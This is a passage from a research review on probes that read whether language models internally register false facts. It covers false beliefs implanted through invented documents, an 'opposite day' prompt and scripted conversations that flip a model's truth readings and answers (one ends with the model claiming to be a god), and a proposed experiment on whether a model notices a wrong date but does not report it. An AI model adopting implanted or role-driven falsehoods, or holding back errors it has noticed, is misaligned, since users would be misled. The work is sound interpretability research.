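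Slocum and colleagues also used probes on models that had received a false fact only in the prompt. The probes usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, unless the falsehood was blatant. This seems to conflict with the falsity words that Sutradhar and Roger found. The two studies used different models and prompts, and their methods may also have measured different things. The probes were applied to the model's activity after a question and a proposed answer. If the prompt states that cakes bake at 450°F, a probe may classify "450°F" as true because the prompt makes it the expected answer.

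Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes that could tell most implanted falsehoods from genuine facts, but they warn that this does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods. One such probe responded partly to how "normal" a statement seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to that difference.

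### When the conversation changes the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a probe can easily classify an expected answer as true even when it is false. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using simple questions followed by "yes" or "no", and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones well. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question with the reverse of the truth. After a few examples, the probe classified the wrong answers as true and the right ones as false.

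The team trained a new probe that also worked on opposite day, and used it to follow the model through longer conversations. In one scripted conversation, the model's lines described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed that it was a god. By the end, the probe's readings had reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but had changed little for basic science. The model's answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

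Coherent false text did not always have this effect. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings for questions related to the story hardly changed. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. The researchers suggest that the readings follow the role the model is playing. A user's report with one wrong date gives the model no such role, so these results do not predict how it would respond to that error.

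Internal measurements are harder to interpret in long texts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that preceding sentences often changed a probe's output even when they should not have affected whether the statement was true. If a probe trained on isolated sentences stops detecting a falsehood in a long document, the model may have stopped registering it, or the probe may no longer work there.

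The size of the models also limits what these studies show, since Minerva-7B and Qwen3-8B are far smaller than the leading models. In the Gemma family, the reversals were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to notice more conflicts with what they know, which might make false facts harder to implant. Larger models could therefore be better at registering a false claim in some settings and more easily swayed by a conversation in others.

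### The missing experiment

A search found no studies that kept one falsehood the same, varied the length or coherence of the surrounding text, and measured the model's internal response. Such a study would most directly test whether surrounding text makes a model miss an error or only stops it from reporting one.

Researchers could put the wrong date for *Origin*, 1869, in biographies of different lengths, some with their sentences shuffled. They would then use the lens to count falsity words inside the model at two points, at the end of the sentence with the date and just before the answer. Repeating the counts on copies with the correct date, 1859, would show whether the lens itself behaves differently in longer texts.

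If the difference between the two copies shrank at the date as the text grew, the model would probably be registering the error less. If the difference stayed the same at the date but disappeared before the answer, the model would have registered the error but not carried the information forward. If the difference remained until just before an answer that did not mention the date, the model would have had the information available but not reported it. Researchers could also track the difference through the model's written reasoning. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that checks for conflicts at every token a model writes.

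The extra pages would have to come before the date in some versions and after it in others. Pages after the date cannot change how the model processes the date when it first reads it. If those pages still made the model less likely to report the error, the failure would have to occur after the model had read the date.
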